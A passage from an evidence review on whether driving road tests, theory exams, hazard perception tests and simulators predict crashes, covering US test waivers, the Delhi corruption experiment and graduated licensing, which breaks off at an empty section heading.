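Failing the road test several times should be a better sign of poor driving than failing once. Suppose that half of all learners are ready and pass 60% of the tests they take, while the other half are unready and pass 20%. About 67% of people who fail once would be unready, compared with 94% of people who fail four times in a row. The difference would be smaller among real learners, who practise between attempts, but it should remain.

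Each driver's final score comes from only one drive. The scores also include only people who passed, which in Ohio means those with 25 penalty points or fewer, and this limited range makes any relationship between scores and crashes look weaker than it is. Some parts of the score may predict risk better than the total, as the National Academies found for a few items in their Washington State trial.

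Retakes also let some people pass without improving. An unready learner with a 20% chance of passing each time has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. That learner's passing score may look ordinary, but the record of earlier failures still contains useful information.

However, repeated failure may be a sign of something other than poor driving, such as having less money for lessons, no family car to practise in, or a habit of rebooking without practising. The Ohio and New South Wales researchers adjusted for some such differences, but probably not all of them. Anyone deciding what to do about repeated failure needs to know its cause, though someone who only wants to predict crashes mostly doesn't. Extra supervised practice could help if the problem is inexperience. If the main problem is money, requiring more paid lessons could do harm because it might keep poorer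 people from driving.

The possible benefit is also limited, because so few people fail that often. Suppose that 4% of new drivers in New South Wales have failed at least four times, in line with the Carsales figure, and that their crash risk is 1.79 times that of other new drivers. They would account for about 7% of new drivers' crashes. If extra help brought their crash rate down to that of other new drivers, new drivers as a whole would have about 3% fewer crashes.

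## What happens to crashes when the road test is waived, redesigned or evaded?

Researchers can estimate the road test's own effect on safety by studying places where people got a licence without it, took a different version, or paid to avoid it. The American evidence suggests that waiving the test is unlikely to cause a very large rise in crashes, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Studies from other countries that report large effects have serious weaknesses.

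### Wisconsin's waiver

In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Wisconsin had a backlog of about 16,000 road test requests. It began to let 16- and 17-year-olds get a licence without the test if a parent or other adult sponsor signed a waiver. FOX 9's *Wisconsin pilot program launches for teen drivers to waive road test* lists some of the other conditions: applicants had to have completed driver education, held a learner's permit for six months without a violation, and never failed a road test.

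The state also raised the required practice with a parent from 30 hours to 50, according to TMJ4's *DMV wants to make road test waiver program permanent*. But a driving instructor told the station that families did not have to document those hours, and that over 85% of his students drove only with him.

WXPR (2024) reported that by the time the programme ended in December 2023, the state had granted about 171,000 waivers, and 85% of the teenagers who got a probationary licence had used one.

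Kristina Boardman, who ran Wisconsin's Division of Motor Vehicles, gave crash figures to Wisconsin Public Radio when parents had signed about 80,000 waivers, covering 88% of eligible teenagers. Of the drivers who had used the waiver, 3.2% had crashed, compared with 3.9% of those who had taken the test, so tested drivers were about 1.22 times as likely to have crashed. With groups this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Read as cause and effect, it would mean that taking the road test makes people more likely to crash.

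A better explanation is that the groups already differed. Everyone who had failed a road test or recently broken a traffic law had to take the test, and so did anyone whose parents would not sign the waiver. Excluding people who had failed probably explains only a little of the gap. In Ohio, each failed attempt was associated with about 8% more crashes, so even a tested group in which everyone had failed once would have only about 8% more crashes. Violations and parents' doubts may matter more. In an interview reported by WTAQ, Boardman partly credited the eligibility rules for the good results.

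Wisconsin required a clean record, more practice and a parent's signed approval instead of a short drive with an examiner. Parents had usually seen the teenager drive far more than an examiner would. Some presumably signed for convenience, but others refused. One 16-year-old told TMJ4 that her mother had wanted a professional's opinion.

The reported gap also varied. Boardman told WTAQ that tested drivers had a 6% higher crash rate and a 19% higher conviction rate. Around early 2023, her department told TMJ4 that tested drivers' combined rate of crashes and traffic convictions was 18% higher. The figures cover different outcomes and possibly different periods, so they do not show whether the gap was shrinking. They are also not adjusted for how much the teenagers drove, where they lived or how long they had held a licence.

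The figures do make it unlikely that the waiver greatly increased crashes. If it raised its users' crash rate by 20%, then 2.7% of them would have crashed had they taken the test, instead of 3.2%. The tested group would then have to have been about 46% riskier than the waiver users from the start, which is possible given who had to take the test. If the waiver doubled its users' crash rate, the tested group would have to have been about 2.4 times as risky, which is much harder to believe.

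In Wisconsin, 98% of applicants under 18 passed the road test by their second attempt, so even a useful test might have done little to reduce crashes by keeping people off the road. A larger effect would probably have to come from encouraging applicants to practice. In FOX6 News' *Wisconsin DMV waives road test requirement for individuals under 18* (2020), the owner of a driving school said he worried that students would just go through the motions if they knew nobody would test them.

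The teenagers who used the waiver in its first weeks had mostly learned to drive expecting a test, whereas those who started learning in 2022 knew they could probably skip it. Comparing these two groups would be a better way to measure the waiver's effect on driving practice than comparing waived and tested drivers, although researchers would have to allow for the pandemic's effect on traffic.

The Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2023) said it had found "no negative effect on driver safety" when it announced the end of the waiver programme. Governor Tony Evers had tried to make the programme permanent, but lawmakers refused.

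### Mississippi and Georgia

Mississippi stopped giving road tests in June 2020, and a month later the legislature permanently removed the requirement, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Adjustments in Novice Driver Licensing Processes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). Teenagers instead hold a learner's permit for a year, and a parent or guardian signs a statement that the teenager has completed 50 hours of supervised driving.

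Sean Tindell, the state's public safety commissioner, said in the Daily Leader's *Road tests for new driver’s licenses won’t be coming back* (2021) that the old test mostly involved driving around a parking lot and then parking. He thought that people who had driven with the applicant might be better judges. If crashes did not rise after 2020, that would be a reason to doubt the value of this test, but it would provide little evidence about a more demanding test in traffic.

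Mississippi has a poor record on teenage road deaths, but the problem began long before the state abolished its road test. The Mississippi Free Press reports Tindell as saying that the state has ranked first or second in the country for the last 30 years. To find out whether abolishing the test made the problem worse, researchers would need to compare Mississippi's trend with those in similar states that kept their tests.

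The state is now partly reversing course. A bill to bring back a road test for some applicants died in committee in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). But from July 2027 every new driver will have to complete driver education, and Tindell told the Clarke County Tribune that they will also have to pass a road test. Because both requirements will start together, a later fall in crashes would not show which one had helped.

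Georgia waived its road test for less than three weeks. Governor Brian Kemp signed the order on 23 April 2020, when about 30,000 people were waiting for a test. The order covered teenagers who had held a learner's permit for a year and a day without a violation, the Associated Press (2020) reported. About 20,000 got licences this way. After criticism from safety advocates, Kemp reversed the order on 12 May and told everyone licensed under the waiver to take the test by 30 September.

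Researchers almost never get to study people who drove alone before taking the exam, but this reversal created such a group. Linking their exam results to their crashes in the months before the test could help with range restriction. At Ohio's crash rates for 16-year-olds, 20,000 new drivers would have about 1,000 crashes in four and a half months. The data would be imperfect, since driving alone would have given them extra practice before the test, and a crash might have made some of them more careful.

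### Comparing American states

In *Examining the Driver Licensing System and Practices for Teen Drivers in NC*, Owens, Carter and colleagues at the University of North Carolina (2026) found that 24 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) let third parties such as driving schools give road tests, and 18 offer the theory exam online. They then searched for evidence on how these practices affect safety, but none of the 20 relevant publications they found evaluated online or third-party testing.

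They also found six states that can waive the road test under certain conditions, though some still assess the learner's driving in another way. In Kansas, instructors judge different skills throughout a driving course. In Nebraska, an instructor gives an approved road test as part of the course. West and Hall's British research suggests that instructors can judge learners fairly well, but a driving school has a commercial reason not to fail its customers. South Carolina deals with this risk by randomly retesting some applicants who passed with a third party.

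Owens and colleagues had no evaluations to rely on, so they made a rough comparison. For each state, they divided the average annual number of fatal crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19 in 2022 and 2023 by the number of licensed drivers of that age. States with third-party road tests had about 1.3 more fatal crashes per 10,000 drivers than states without them, while states with online theory exams had about 0.4 fewer than states without those.

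Some of this came from one state's bad data. Kentucky reported only 15 licensed 16-year-olds in 2023, while Kansas, which has a smaller population, reported 20,065. Dividing Kentucky's crashes by so few drivers made its crash rate about three times that of most other states. Kentucky allows third-party road tests and does not offer the theory exam online, so it distorted both comparisons. When the researchers removed it, the gap for third-party tests shrank and the gap for online exams disappeared.

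The data are too limited to support Owens and colleagues' conclusion that any differences in safety are likely to be small, if they exist at all. Fatal crashes are a small fraction of all crashes, rates varied widely among states with the same rules, and nobody knew how many teenagers in each state had used the third-party or online option. If only a few had, even a large effect on them would hardly change the state's rate. The researchers acknowledge most of these problems, and they recommend recording how each person took the test and linking that to crash records.

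Some states are changing the exam, and the effect of these changes on crashes will also need to be checked. Georgia offers a road test in which a remote examiner watches through cameras and gives instructions by phone. Virginia has piloted an automated test that uses AI to analyse drivers' eye movements but, according to Owens and colleagues, has not published data on how well it works.

### Easier and harder tests

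South Korea began relaxing its licensing process in 2010 and simplified the skills part of its driving test on 10 June 2011. An interrupted time-series analysis, which looks for a break in a trend after a rule changes, found that collisions and injuries per registered vehicle began to rise that November. It attributed the rise to the easier licensing.

The timing is suggestive, but the new rules applied only to new drivers, so they would have affected total collisions slowly. If people who had passed the easier test would otherwise have caused 2% of collisions by November, doubling their crash rate would have raised the national total by only about 2%. The analysis also found a rising trend in deaths, whereas the International Transport Forum reports a marked fall in Korean road deaths starting in 2012. Other influences on deaths were evidently stronger than any effect of the test.

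An easier test can also increase crashes by adding more new drivers, even if each is as safe as those who passed the old test. Hur (2011), in *Increasing number of students prepare for driver's license test*, described university students hurrying to get a licence that summer because the skills test had become easier.

South Korea introduced a tougher test in December 2016. In *운전면허시험 강화에 따른 교통안전 효과 분석 연구*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied its effects on safety using traffic statistics and public opinion. They judged that the new test distinguished adequately between candidates and that people thought it fairer than the old one, but that it was not yet as useful in practice as drivers expected. These findings do not show that the tougher test reduced crashes.

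Britain tried out a redesigned road test before adopting it. In 2015 and 2016, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) compared people who passed the existing test with people who passed a new version, which included driving with a sat nav. The Transport Research Laboratory also followed a national comparison group from test centres outside the main trial.

According to DVSA's *The driving test trial* (2017), the type of test made no difference to the share of drivers who reported a collision in their first six months, or to reported collisions per 1,000 miles over the same period. The summary gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. If 10% of new drivers have a collision in six months, researchers need about 3,200 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction.

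Both groups in the main trial reported slightly fewer near-collisions than the national comparison group. One of them had taken the existing test, so the new test is not an obvious explanation. The same instructors taught candidates for both tests, and they may have taught everyone a little differently because of the trial. This could have spread any benefit of the new test to both groups and made a difference between them harder to find.

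There was little reason to expect a large effect anyway, because the new test was no harder to pass and candidates prepared for it in much the same way, apart from using a sat nav more. People liked the new test and thought it was closer to real driving, but this is only evidence of face validity.

The demanding assessment in the University of Alabama at Birmingham study lasted about an hour and covered highways, shopping districts, residential streets and winding rural roads. A driver rehabilitation specialist ran it in a car with dual controls near the end of the teenagers' learner's permit period, and the teenagers and their parents got feedback afterwards.

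The estimated 53% reduction in crash risk does not establish that a harder test would succeed where Britain's redesign did not, because the uncertainty could be very large. Claims Journal, which reported the result, gave neither the number of teenagers nor a margin of error. With 150 teenagers in each group and a crash rate like Ohio's, for example, a 53% reduction would have a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 77%. The researchers called for further studies to see whether the effect could be replicated.

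The reason for the reduction is also unclear. Teenagers assigned to the assessment practised more, and in more varied situations. But the same project gave some families an online programme for planning and recording practice, which made practice better and more varied without reducing crashes. Perhaps the feedback helped, or teenagers realised during an hour of difficult driving how much they still had to learn. The true effect may also be much smaller than 53%. The result justifies repeating the experiment with thousands of learners, but it is weak evidence of what a harder licence test would achieve.

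### Paying to avoid the test in Delhi

In Delhi, many people got a licence without taking a real test. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 men applying for a licence in 2004 and 2005. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Men in the first group would get a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical monthly salary in the sample, if they got a licence within 31 days of their learner's permit. Those in the second could take up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons. The third, a comparison group, got neither.

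Those who got a licence were then given a surprise test by a driving school that did not know which group they were in. It began with basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake and where the clutch was. Anyone who could not answer all of them failed without going on the road.

| Group | Licence holders who failed the surprise test | Official test-takers who passed first time | Official test-takers who failed the surprise test |
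|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61% | 65% | 35% |
| Bonus | 69% | 67% | 44% |
| Free lessons | 11% | 68% | 12% |

The last two columns cover people who first tried to get a licence without help and took the official test. The lesson group could drive much better than the others, but passed the official test at almost the same rate. People who failed the surprise test had done slightly better on the official test than people who passed the surprise test. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that officials were failing applicants arbitrarily, and that this pushed applicants towards paying for help.

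About three quarters of those who got a licence hired an agent, an unofficial go-between who dealt with the licensing office for them. Only 12% of people who used an agent took the official test, compared with 94% of those who did not use one.

The researchers then sent actors to 224 agents with different stories. Every agent who met an actor who said he couldn't drive offered to get him a licence, for only about 60 rupees more than the usual price of roughly 1,300. But only half would help someone who had no proof of address. Bertrand and colleagues suggest this is because an official's superiors can check later whether a document exists, but cannot easily check whether an applicant drove well.

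*Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the later published version of the experiment, found that the lesson group was also more likely than the comparison group to get a licence. The working paper had found no statistically significant difference. Driving skill may therefore have helped somewhat, though not through any visible advantage on the official test.

Being able to avoid the test also seems to have weakened the incentive to learn. Among people who got a licence, 77% of the bonus group said nobody had taught them to drive, compared with 49% of the comparison group. But everyone in the experiment faced the same corrupt system, so it cannot show how much better people would have learned to drive under an honest exam.

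The experiment also does not show how many crashes the missing tests caused, because it measured performance on another test. Bertrand and colleagues point out that an incompetent person with a licence will not necessarily drive. Some may have taken lessons before driving alone. Even so, a licence in Delhi was very poor evidence that its holder could drive a car.

### Abolishing a corrupt test in Mexico

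Some Mexican governments dealt with corruption in licensing by abolishing the tests. Cervantes compared accident records from 87 large urban municipalities between 1997 and 2008, adjusting for other differences between places and years. Abolishing both the written and the driving test was associated with about 1,800 more accidents a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 19, more than double the previous rate. The rate of fatal accidents in this age group tripled.

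These estimates are probably much too high. Cervantes also found 25 more fatal accidents per 100,000 people of all ages, but cites a national road death rate of only 21.7 per 100,000. Cities can differ from the country as a whole, but it is hard to believe that abolishing an exam for new drivers raised fatal accidents by more than the entire national road death rate.

The ages do not fit well either. Fatal accidents among teenagers rose by about 50 per 100,000 teenagers. If 15- to 19-year-olds made up a tenth of the population, they would account for only 5 of the 25 additional fatal accidents per 100,000 people. The other 20 would involve other age groups, including many drivers who already had a licence when the tests ended. Something else probably changed in the same places, such as traffic, policing or how officials recorded accidents.

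Cervantes also describes an analysis by Grabiszewski and Horenstein that reached the opposite result. Mexico City abolished its driving test in January 2004, and they found fewer accidents afterward. They suggest that people drove more carefully because they knew other drivers might be untrained. This is possible, but a before-and-after comparison of one city cannot separate this effect from other influences on accidents at the time.

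## Do theory exams, hazard perception tests and simulators predict crashes?

Hazard perception tests and driving simulators weakly predict crashes. In the largest studies, people who did badly crashed roughly a quarter more often than people who did well. Most of the evidence on theory exams comes from countries that introduced one, and it shows no effect on crashes.

### Theory exams

In a meta-analysis cited by SWOV, Elvik and colleagues combined ten mostly older studies and found that adding a theory exam to the licensing process had no effect on crash risk. After Britain introduced its theory test in the 1990s, Simpson and colleagues found that new drivers' attitudes and behaviour had improved somewhat, but that their crash risk had not fallen.

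These researchers measured the effect of requiring the exam, not whether people with high scores crash less. A theory exam could distinguish safer drivers from riskier ones and still have no effect on crashes if almost everyone who fails soon passes. The evidence on individual scores is more indirect. Swedish learners with higher theory scores had fewer shortcomings on the road test, but the road test predicts crashes poorly.

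Knowledge of the rules is probably not what new drivers lack most. A driver can know who has priority at a junction and still not notice a van about to pull out. *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) cites an analysis of police reports that attributed about 87% of young drivers' crashes to failures in visual scanning, attention and speed management.

### How a hazard perception test works

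A hazard perception test is meant to measure that kind of noticing. In the British version, described in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025), candidates watch clips showing the road from a driver's viewpoint and press a button when they notice a developing hazard. A developing hazard is something that will eventually force the driver to act, for example by slowing down or steering away.

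Each hazard has a scoring window divided into five parts. Pressing the button in the first part earns five points, and pressing it in the last part earns one. Pressing before or after the window earns nothing. In one clip, an emergency vehicle approaches a narrow bridge from the other side. The window opens when the vehicle's blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes once the vehicle has reached the bridge and the conflict is obvious. Software checks for constant pressing and can disqualify people who do it.

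A button press doesn't show what the candidate saw, so someone who reacts to a harmless cyclist at the right moment gets the same points as someone who noticed the blue lights. Researchers at the University of Queensland deal with this by making people click on the road user they are worried about. *Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers* (Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this test with 30 clips and scored people on their average response time. A missed hazard was given a response time three standard deviations above the average.

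Both versions reward fast responses, but a slow response doesn't always mean that the driver noticed the hazard late. In *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*, Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that police drivers may notice a hazard early but delay pressing the button because they are confident of avoiding it. An alternative test stops the clip just as the hazard begins and asks drivers to choose what happens next from four answers. Kroll and colleagues describe a study of fire service drivers in which low-risk drivers did better on this test than high-risk drivers, but the two groups' response times did not differ.

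Researchers usually check a hazard perception test by seeing whether experienced drivers do better than learners, which takes far fewer people than a study of crashes. Helman and colleagues compared the two groups on the computer-generated clips that began to replace Britain's original videos in 2015. The experienced drivers, who had held a licence for about 22 years on average, scored 55.6 out of 100. The learners, more than half of whom had never driven on a road, scored 48.3.

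The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner only about 60% of the time. A test that separates such different groups this poorly is unlikely to help much in identifying the safer of two learners.

The learners did better on two of the 18 hazards. Helman and colleagues speculate that, for one of these, the learners recognised an unusual combination of elements from their practice materials. The researchers recommend comparing candidates' scores with their later collisions, which nobody had done for the computer-generated clips.

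### Hazard scores and crashes in Australia

Queensland is a good place to make that comparison because people there take the hazard perception test after they have begun to drive alone. When the state introduced the test in 2008, drivers had to pass it to move on from the first stage of their provisional licence, and about 7,000 took it each month, according to the University of Queensland (2008). Those who failed could keep driving under restrictions, so researchers could follow low scorers as well as high scorers, which reduces range restriction.

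Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) found that drivers who failed a video-based hazard perception test used for licensing were 25% more likely than those who passed to have an active crash in the following year (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%). They defined an active crash as one in which the driver's car was moving but not parking or reversing, and they controlled for age, sex and exposure. Drivers who failed were also 17% more likely to have had an active crash between getting their provisional licence and taking the test (6% to 29%).

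The 25% figure may be too high. Horswill and colleagues derived their pass mark from the data using an ROC curve, which compares possible pass marks by how many of the drivers who crashed would fail and how many of the others would. A mark chosen this way partly reflects chance patterns in the data, so it would probably do somewhat worse with a new group of drivers. The three researchers also designed the Queensland test, according to the University of Queensland's *Perception at the wheel*.

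The restrictions on drivers who failed could instead hide some of their risk. According to SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, these drivers were barred from carrying friends or driving in the dark for another year, and still crashed more. But the researchers' pass mark may not have matched the official one. If it was stricter, some of the drivers they counted as failing would have moved on to the next stage as normal.

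SWOV calls performance on a hazard perception test a good predictor of new drivers' crash risk. That seems generous, because flagging drivers with a relative risk of 1.25 identifies only slightly more of those who will crash than choosing the same number at random. The 25% increase is similar to the one associated with three failed road tests in Ohio. The increase was larger in New South Wales, but among drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice.

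Victoria's earlier hazard perception test had low reliability, which researchers attributed partly to its short length and partly to clips that drew responses inconsistent with the rest of the test. New drivers' scores still helped predict which of them would have fatal or serious injury accidents. The scores helped predict less serious injury accidents only for 18-year-old women. This result may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why the test would work only for that group.

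The researchers expected a longer test with better clips to predict more. Standard test theory supports this, up to a point. If a test has reliability r, doubling its length with clips of the same quality gives:

new reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A few more minutes of testing would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.57. The test's correlation with crashes would then grow by a factor of √(0.57 / 0.4), or about 1.2. That improvement would be worth the extra time, but it would only raise a correlation of 0.05 to 0.06.

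### Did Britain's hazard test reduce crashes?

Horswill's review *Hazard Perception in Driving* cites an estimate that Britain's hazard perception test reduced new drivers' crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed crashes, by 11.3% in the year after their test. The estimate comes from *Cohort II*, a larger successor to Maycock and Forsyth's cohort study. Britain introduced the hazard perception test during the study, so the researchers could compare new drivers who had taken it with those who had not.

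The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to take the test, so other changes around the same time could have contributed to the fall. The estimate is also very uncertain. Kroll and colleagues give 0.3% as the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, which implies an upper end of about 21%. They cite a calculation that the test prevents 1,076 injury collisions and 8,535 damage-only collisions a year, saving nearly £90 million. At the lower end of the interval, the same calculation would give only about £2.4 million.

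If the test did reduce crashes by 11%, it probably did so mainly by making learners prepare for it. Permanently refusing a licence to the worst fifth of candidates would lower the average crash rate of new drivers by only about 5% if those candidates had 1.25 times the crash risk of the rest. Candidates can retake the test, so the actual effect of keeping them off the road should be smaller still. Preparation was much more widespread, as Helman and colleagues cite a finding that 96% of British candidates used practice materials for the hazard test.

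### Does hazard training make people safer?

Evidence is mixed on whether hazard perception training reduces crashes, as it should if preparing for the test makes people safer. SWOV describes a large randomised US trial of a course called Risk Awareness and Perception Training. Young men who took it had fewer crashes in their first year of driving alone, but young women did not. SWOV suggests this may be because women had a lower crash risk to begin with. That could be right, but an effect in only one sex is less convincing than an effect in both.

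*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) reports a British trial that offered online hazard perception training to randomly chosen learners. Over their first 12 months of driving, the 769 survey respondents offered the training did not report significantly fewer collisions than the 925 in the control group.

Only 11% of those offered the training completed at least one of its three modules, although the share was probably higher among people who answered the surveys. The results suggest about 6% fewer collisions in the group offered training, but the margin of error runs from roughly a quarter fewer to almost a fifth more. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the training works, but better evidence that offering it as an optional extra would achieve little, because few people would use it.

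Learners who did use it needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test, which includes the hazard clips (1.19 on average, compared with 1.37 in the control group). Weekley and colleagues also say that these learners later broke the speed limit less often. But their summary gives the trained learners a higher speeding score than the control group (14.3 compared with 11.4, on a scale where 100 means speeding all the time), so either the figures or the description must be wrong.

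Kuipers and colleagues found that hazard training in the Netherlands improved exam results but not safety. Among 2,372 people who had learned to drive partly on simulators, they compared those who received about four hours of hazard awareness training with those whose simulators did not offer it. The trained students needed fewer hours of lessons on the road and were more likely to pass the road test the first time, but they had about as many accidents as the others after getting their licences.

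The lead researcher works for the company that developed the training, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain why the study found no effect on accidents. The study was not randomised and could have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that better exam results after training do not necessarily mean safer driving later.

### The Washington State trial

The National Academies project included a trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State. The researchers randomly assigned seven driving schools, not individual learners, to one of two programmes. Students at some schools did 18 hazard perception exercises about curves, intersections and the risk of hitting a vehicle ahead. They had to click where a hidden hazard might appear, or on a clue that one was coming. Students at the other schools watched videos about vehicle maintenance.

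The training clearly improved scores on the hazard perception test:

| Group | Before training | Just after training | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard training | 39% | 63% | 58% |
| Control | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Only 210 students completed the follow-up. The test had no time limit and used the same questions each time, so some students may have learned the answers rather than the skill. Repetition alone cannot explain the improvement, since the control group took the same test and barely improved. But the trained students had practised on the same three types of scenario that the test used, so a test with new types would better check what they had learned.

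The trial used a phone app to record hard braking, hard cornering, hard acceleration, phone use, and driving at least 10 mph over the speed limit. It did not measure crashes. About two thirds of the students installed the app. Of the trips the researchers could match to licensing records, only 35% took place after the student had a licence, so much of the data comes from teenagers driving with a supervising adult.

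The National Academies' summary lists reduced distracted driving among its main findings, with 17 fewer phone-use events per 100 miles in the trained group than in the control group. This figure is the difference between the two groups' changes. Phone use rose by about 16 events per 100 miles in the control group and fell by about 2 in the trained group. The training may have prevented an increase, but it made little difference to a very common habit, since the average across all students was 114 events per 100 miles.

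The results for speeding were worse. Speeding fell by 2.4 events per 100 miles in the control group, but by only about 0.6 in the trained group. Hard braking did not differ significantly between the groups, although people who notice hazards earlier should need to brake hard less often. The two groups had differed in phone use and speeding before the training. With only seven schools, something unusual at one or two of them could explain the later differences, both good and bad.

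The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the drivers into four groups by their recorded behaviour. The highest-risk group contained 56 people. Only one of the hazard test's three parts, the questions about hitting a vehicle ahead, predicted whether a driver was in this group. Drivers who scored 10 percentage points higher on these questions had about 17% lower odds of being in it, a figure the National Academies round to 20%.

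This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), which is weak evidence given that the researchers tested three sets of questions. A second model, which used all four risk groups, gave stronger evidence for the same questions (p = 0.007). Scores on the curve and intersection questions did not predict risk in either model.

The researchers also tried to use the 122 items on the Washington road test to predict which of the four risk groups each driver belonged to. They built a model with 248 drivers and tested it on 64 others. It classified 94% of the first set correctly, but only 36% of the second. With so many items and so few drivers, a model can fit patterns in one set of drivers that don't hold for others.

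Measured by the share of drivers classified correctly, the road test results added nothing. The model was right for 36% of drivers, while putting everyone in the lowest-risk group, which held 25 of the 64 drivers, would have been right for 39%. The National Academies instead compare the 36% with the 25% expected from guessing among the four groups at random, and conclude that the model has modest predictive value.

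The researchers also combined the most useful items into 12 sets of related errors, two of which predicted being in a higher risk group. Each one-unit increase in the score was associated with 29% higher odds for poor lane control and intersection speed, and 33% higher odds for failures in parallel parking and hill parking. The scores are statistical composites, so a one-unit increase does not correspond to one extra mistake.

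Even if none of the 12 sets were related to risk, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent. The researchers had also already used mostly the same drivers to identify and remove items that didn't help predict risk, which makes false positives more likely. Poor lane control is a plausible sign of unsafe driving, but parking failures are less obviously related to it, and a separate set of parallel parking errors showed no relationship with risk.

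The National Academies recommend giving both sets of errors more weight in the road test and adding a hazard perception test before it. The first recommendation seems premature until someone repeats the analysis with new drivers and real crashes. The National Academies also suggest 63% as a possible pass mark for the hazard test. That was the trained group's average score, so about half of the trained students would have failed, and the trial did not show that those who scored below 63% were dangerous.

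### Ohio's driving simulator

A simulator can put people in situations that would be too dangerous for a road test. In *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), Walshe and colleagues followed 16,914 people under 25 who completed a virtual driving assessment in Ohio on the day they passed the road test. The assessment simulated common serious crash scenarios and recorded the drivers' braking, acceleration, steering and any virtual crashes. The researchers used these measurements to sort the drivers into classes.

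They linked the classes to police-reported crashes using a Cox model, which compares how soon drivers have their first crash and accounts for differences in how long they were followed. Crash risk was 10% below average in the best class, "No Issues" (95% confidence interval 6% to 13%), and 11% above average in the worst, "Major Issues with Dangerous Behavior" (1% to 22%).

The worst class therefore had about 23% more risk than the best. At Ohio's average crash rate, roughly 159 per 1,000 drivers in the worst class would crash in their first year, compared with 129 in the best. Drivers licensed at 18 had a risk 16% above average, so age was about as informative as the simulator's worst result. The simulator added some information beyond age, sex and neighbourhood, since its results held after the researchers adjusted for all three. But they did not adjust for how much people drove.

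Everyone in the study had passed the road test, so range restriction probably made the simulator look less predictive than it would be among all applicants. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where several of the researchers work, says their earlier research found that simulator performance predicted failure on the road test.

One of the researchers, Flaura Winston, invented a virtual driving assessment and has an ownership interest in Diagnostic Driving, the company whose platform the study used. The hospital licensed the technology to the company. The crash data came from police records, which limits the room for bias, but the researchers' choices about how to analyse and present the data could still introduce some. A repeat of the study by a team with no financial interest would be useful.

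Winston called the findings "incredibly important" because they could help direct resources to the drivers who need them most. The potential benefit looks modest, however, because even if extra training brought everyone in the worst class down to average risk, it would prevent only about 10% of that class's crashes.

### Do these tests measure something better?

Hazard perception tests probably measure something relevant to safety that road tests mostly miss. The 2026 review *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* cites studies linking slow responses on these tests to crashes before and after the test, and to more heavy braking in real driving. The Australian results are consistent with this, even though the states used different tests. By contrast, among Ohio drivers who passed their road test, scores were almost useless for predicting crashes over the next year.

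But that comparison favours the hazard test. The Queensland researchers could include drivers who failed, whereas the Ohio scores came only from people who passed. The Queensland researchers also adjusted for exposure and used the data to choose their pass mark. If people who failed the road test could drive alone for a year, road test results might predict crashes about as well as the hazard test does.

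Luck also can't fully explain why the links are so weak. A relative risk of 1.25 corresponds to a correlation far below the highest possible given the role of chance at Ohio's crash rate, even allowing for the information lost by reducing scores to pass or fail. Hazard tests therefore seem to miss most of the differences in risk between drivers.

For now, hazard perception tests and simulators look like slightly better predictors, but neither is accurate enough to justify refusing someone a licence permanently. Requiring a hazard test is reasonable if it is cheap to run, more because of the practice it encourages than because it predicts crashes. The National Academies suggest that people who score badly get more computer training, more practice on the road, or both, but say that researchers still need to find out which works best.

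## Does graduated licensing reduce crashes, and by what means?

Graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. It seems to do this mainly by making them drive less, particularly in dangerous conditions, and there is little evidence that it makes them better drivers. Some research suggests that fatal crashes rise among 18-year-olds, which would offset part of the benefit.

### The usual rules

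New Zealand introduced the first full system in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, a study of young adults in Northern Ireland. Florida became the first American state to follow, in 1996. Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*, describe the three stages that American states typically adopted:

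- Learners may drive only with a licensed driver over 21. They must usually hold the permit for at least six months and complete 30 to 60 hours of supervised driving.
- In the intermediate stage they may drive alone, but only during the day and early evening (for example, from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m.), and usually with no more than one or two passengers.
- They then get full privileges, in some states not until they are 18.

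New South Wales has a longer version, which *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2022) describes in detail. People can get a learner's permit at 16 and a first provisional licence at 17. For at least a year, provisional drivers may not exceed 90 km/h or drive with any alcohol in their blood. A second provisional licence then raises their speed limit to 100 km/h, and after two more years they can apply for an unrestricted licence.

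These rules target risky trips, so they don't depend on predicting which drivers will crash. Risk varies much more between trips than between the groups that exams can identify, whose crash rates differ by only about a quarter even with the better exams. Moore and Morris cite an estimate that American teenage drivers die at over 50 times the rate per mile when driving late at night with several friends as when driving alone in the daytime. Some of that gap must come from who makes such trips and whether they have been drinking, but it is far larger than any difference in crash rates that researchers have found between drivers with good and bad exam results.

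Restricting all new drivers also avoids wrongly refusing licences to some of them. In the imaginary group of 1,000 new drivers, refusing a licence to the 200 whom the exam flagged would have stopped only 29 of the 120 who would crash. A restriction that cut everyone's crash risk by 10% would prevent about 12 crashes, and all 1,000 people could still drive.

### How much crashes fall

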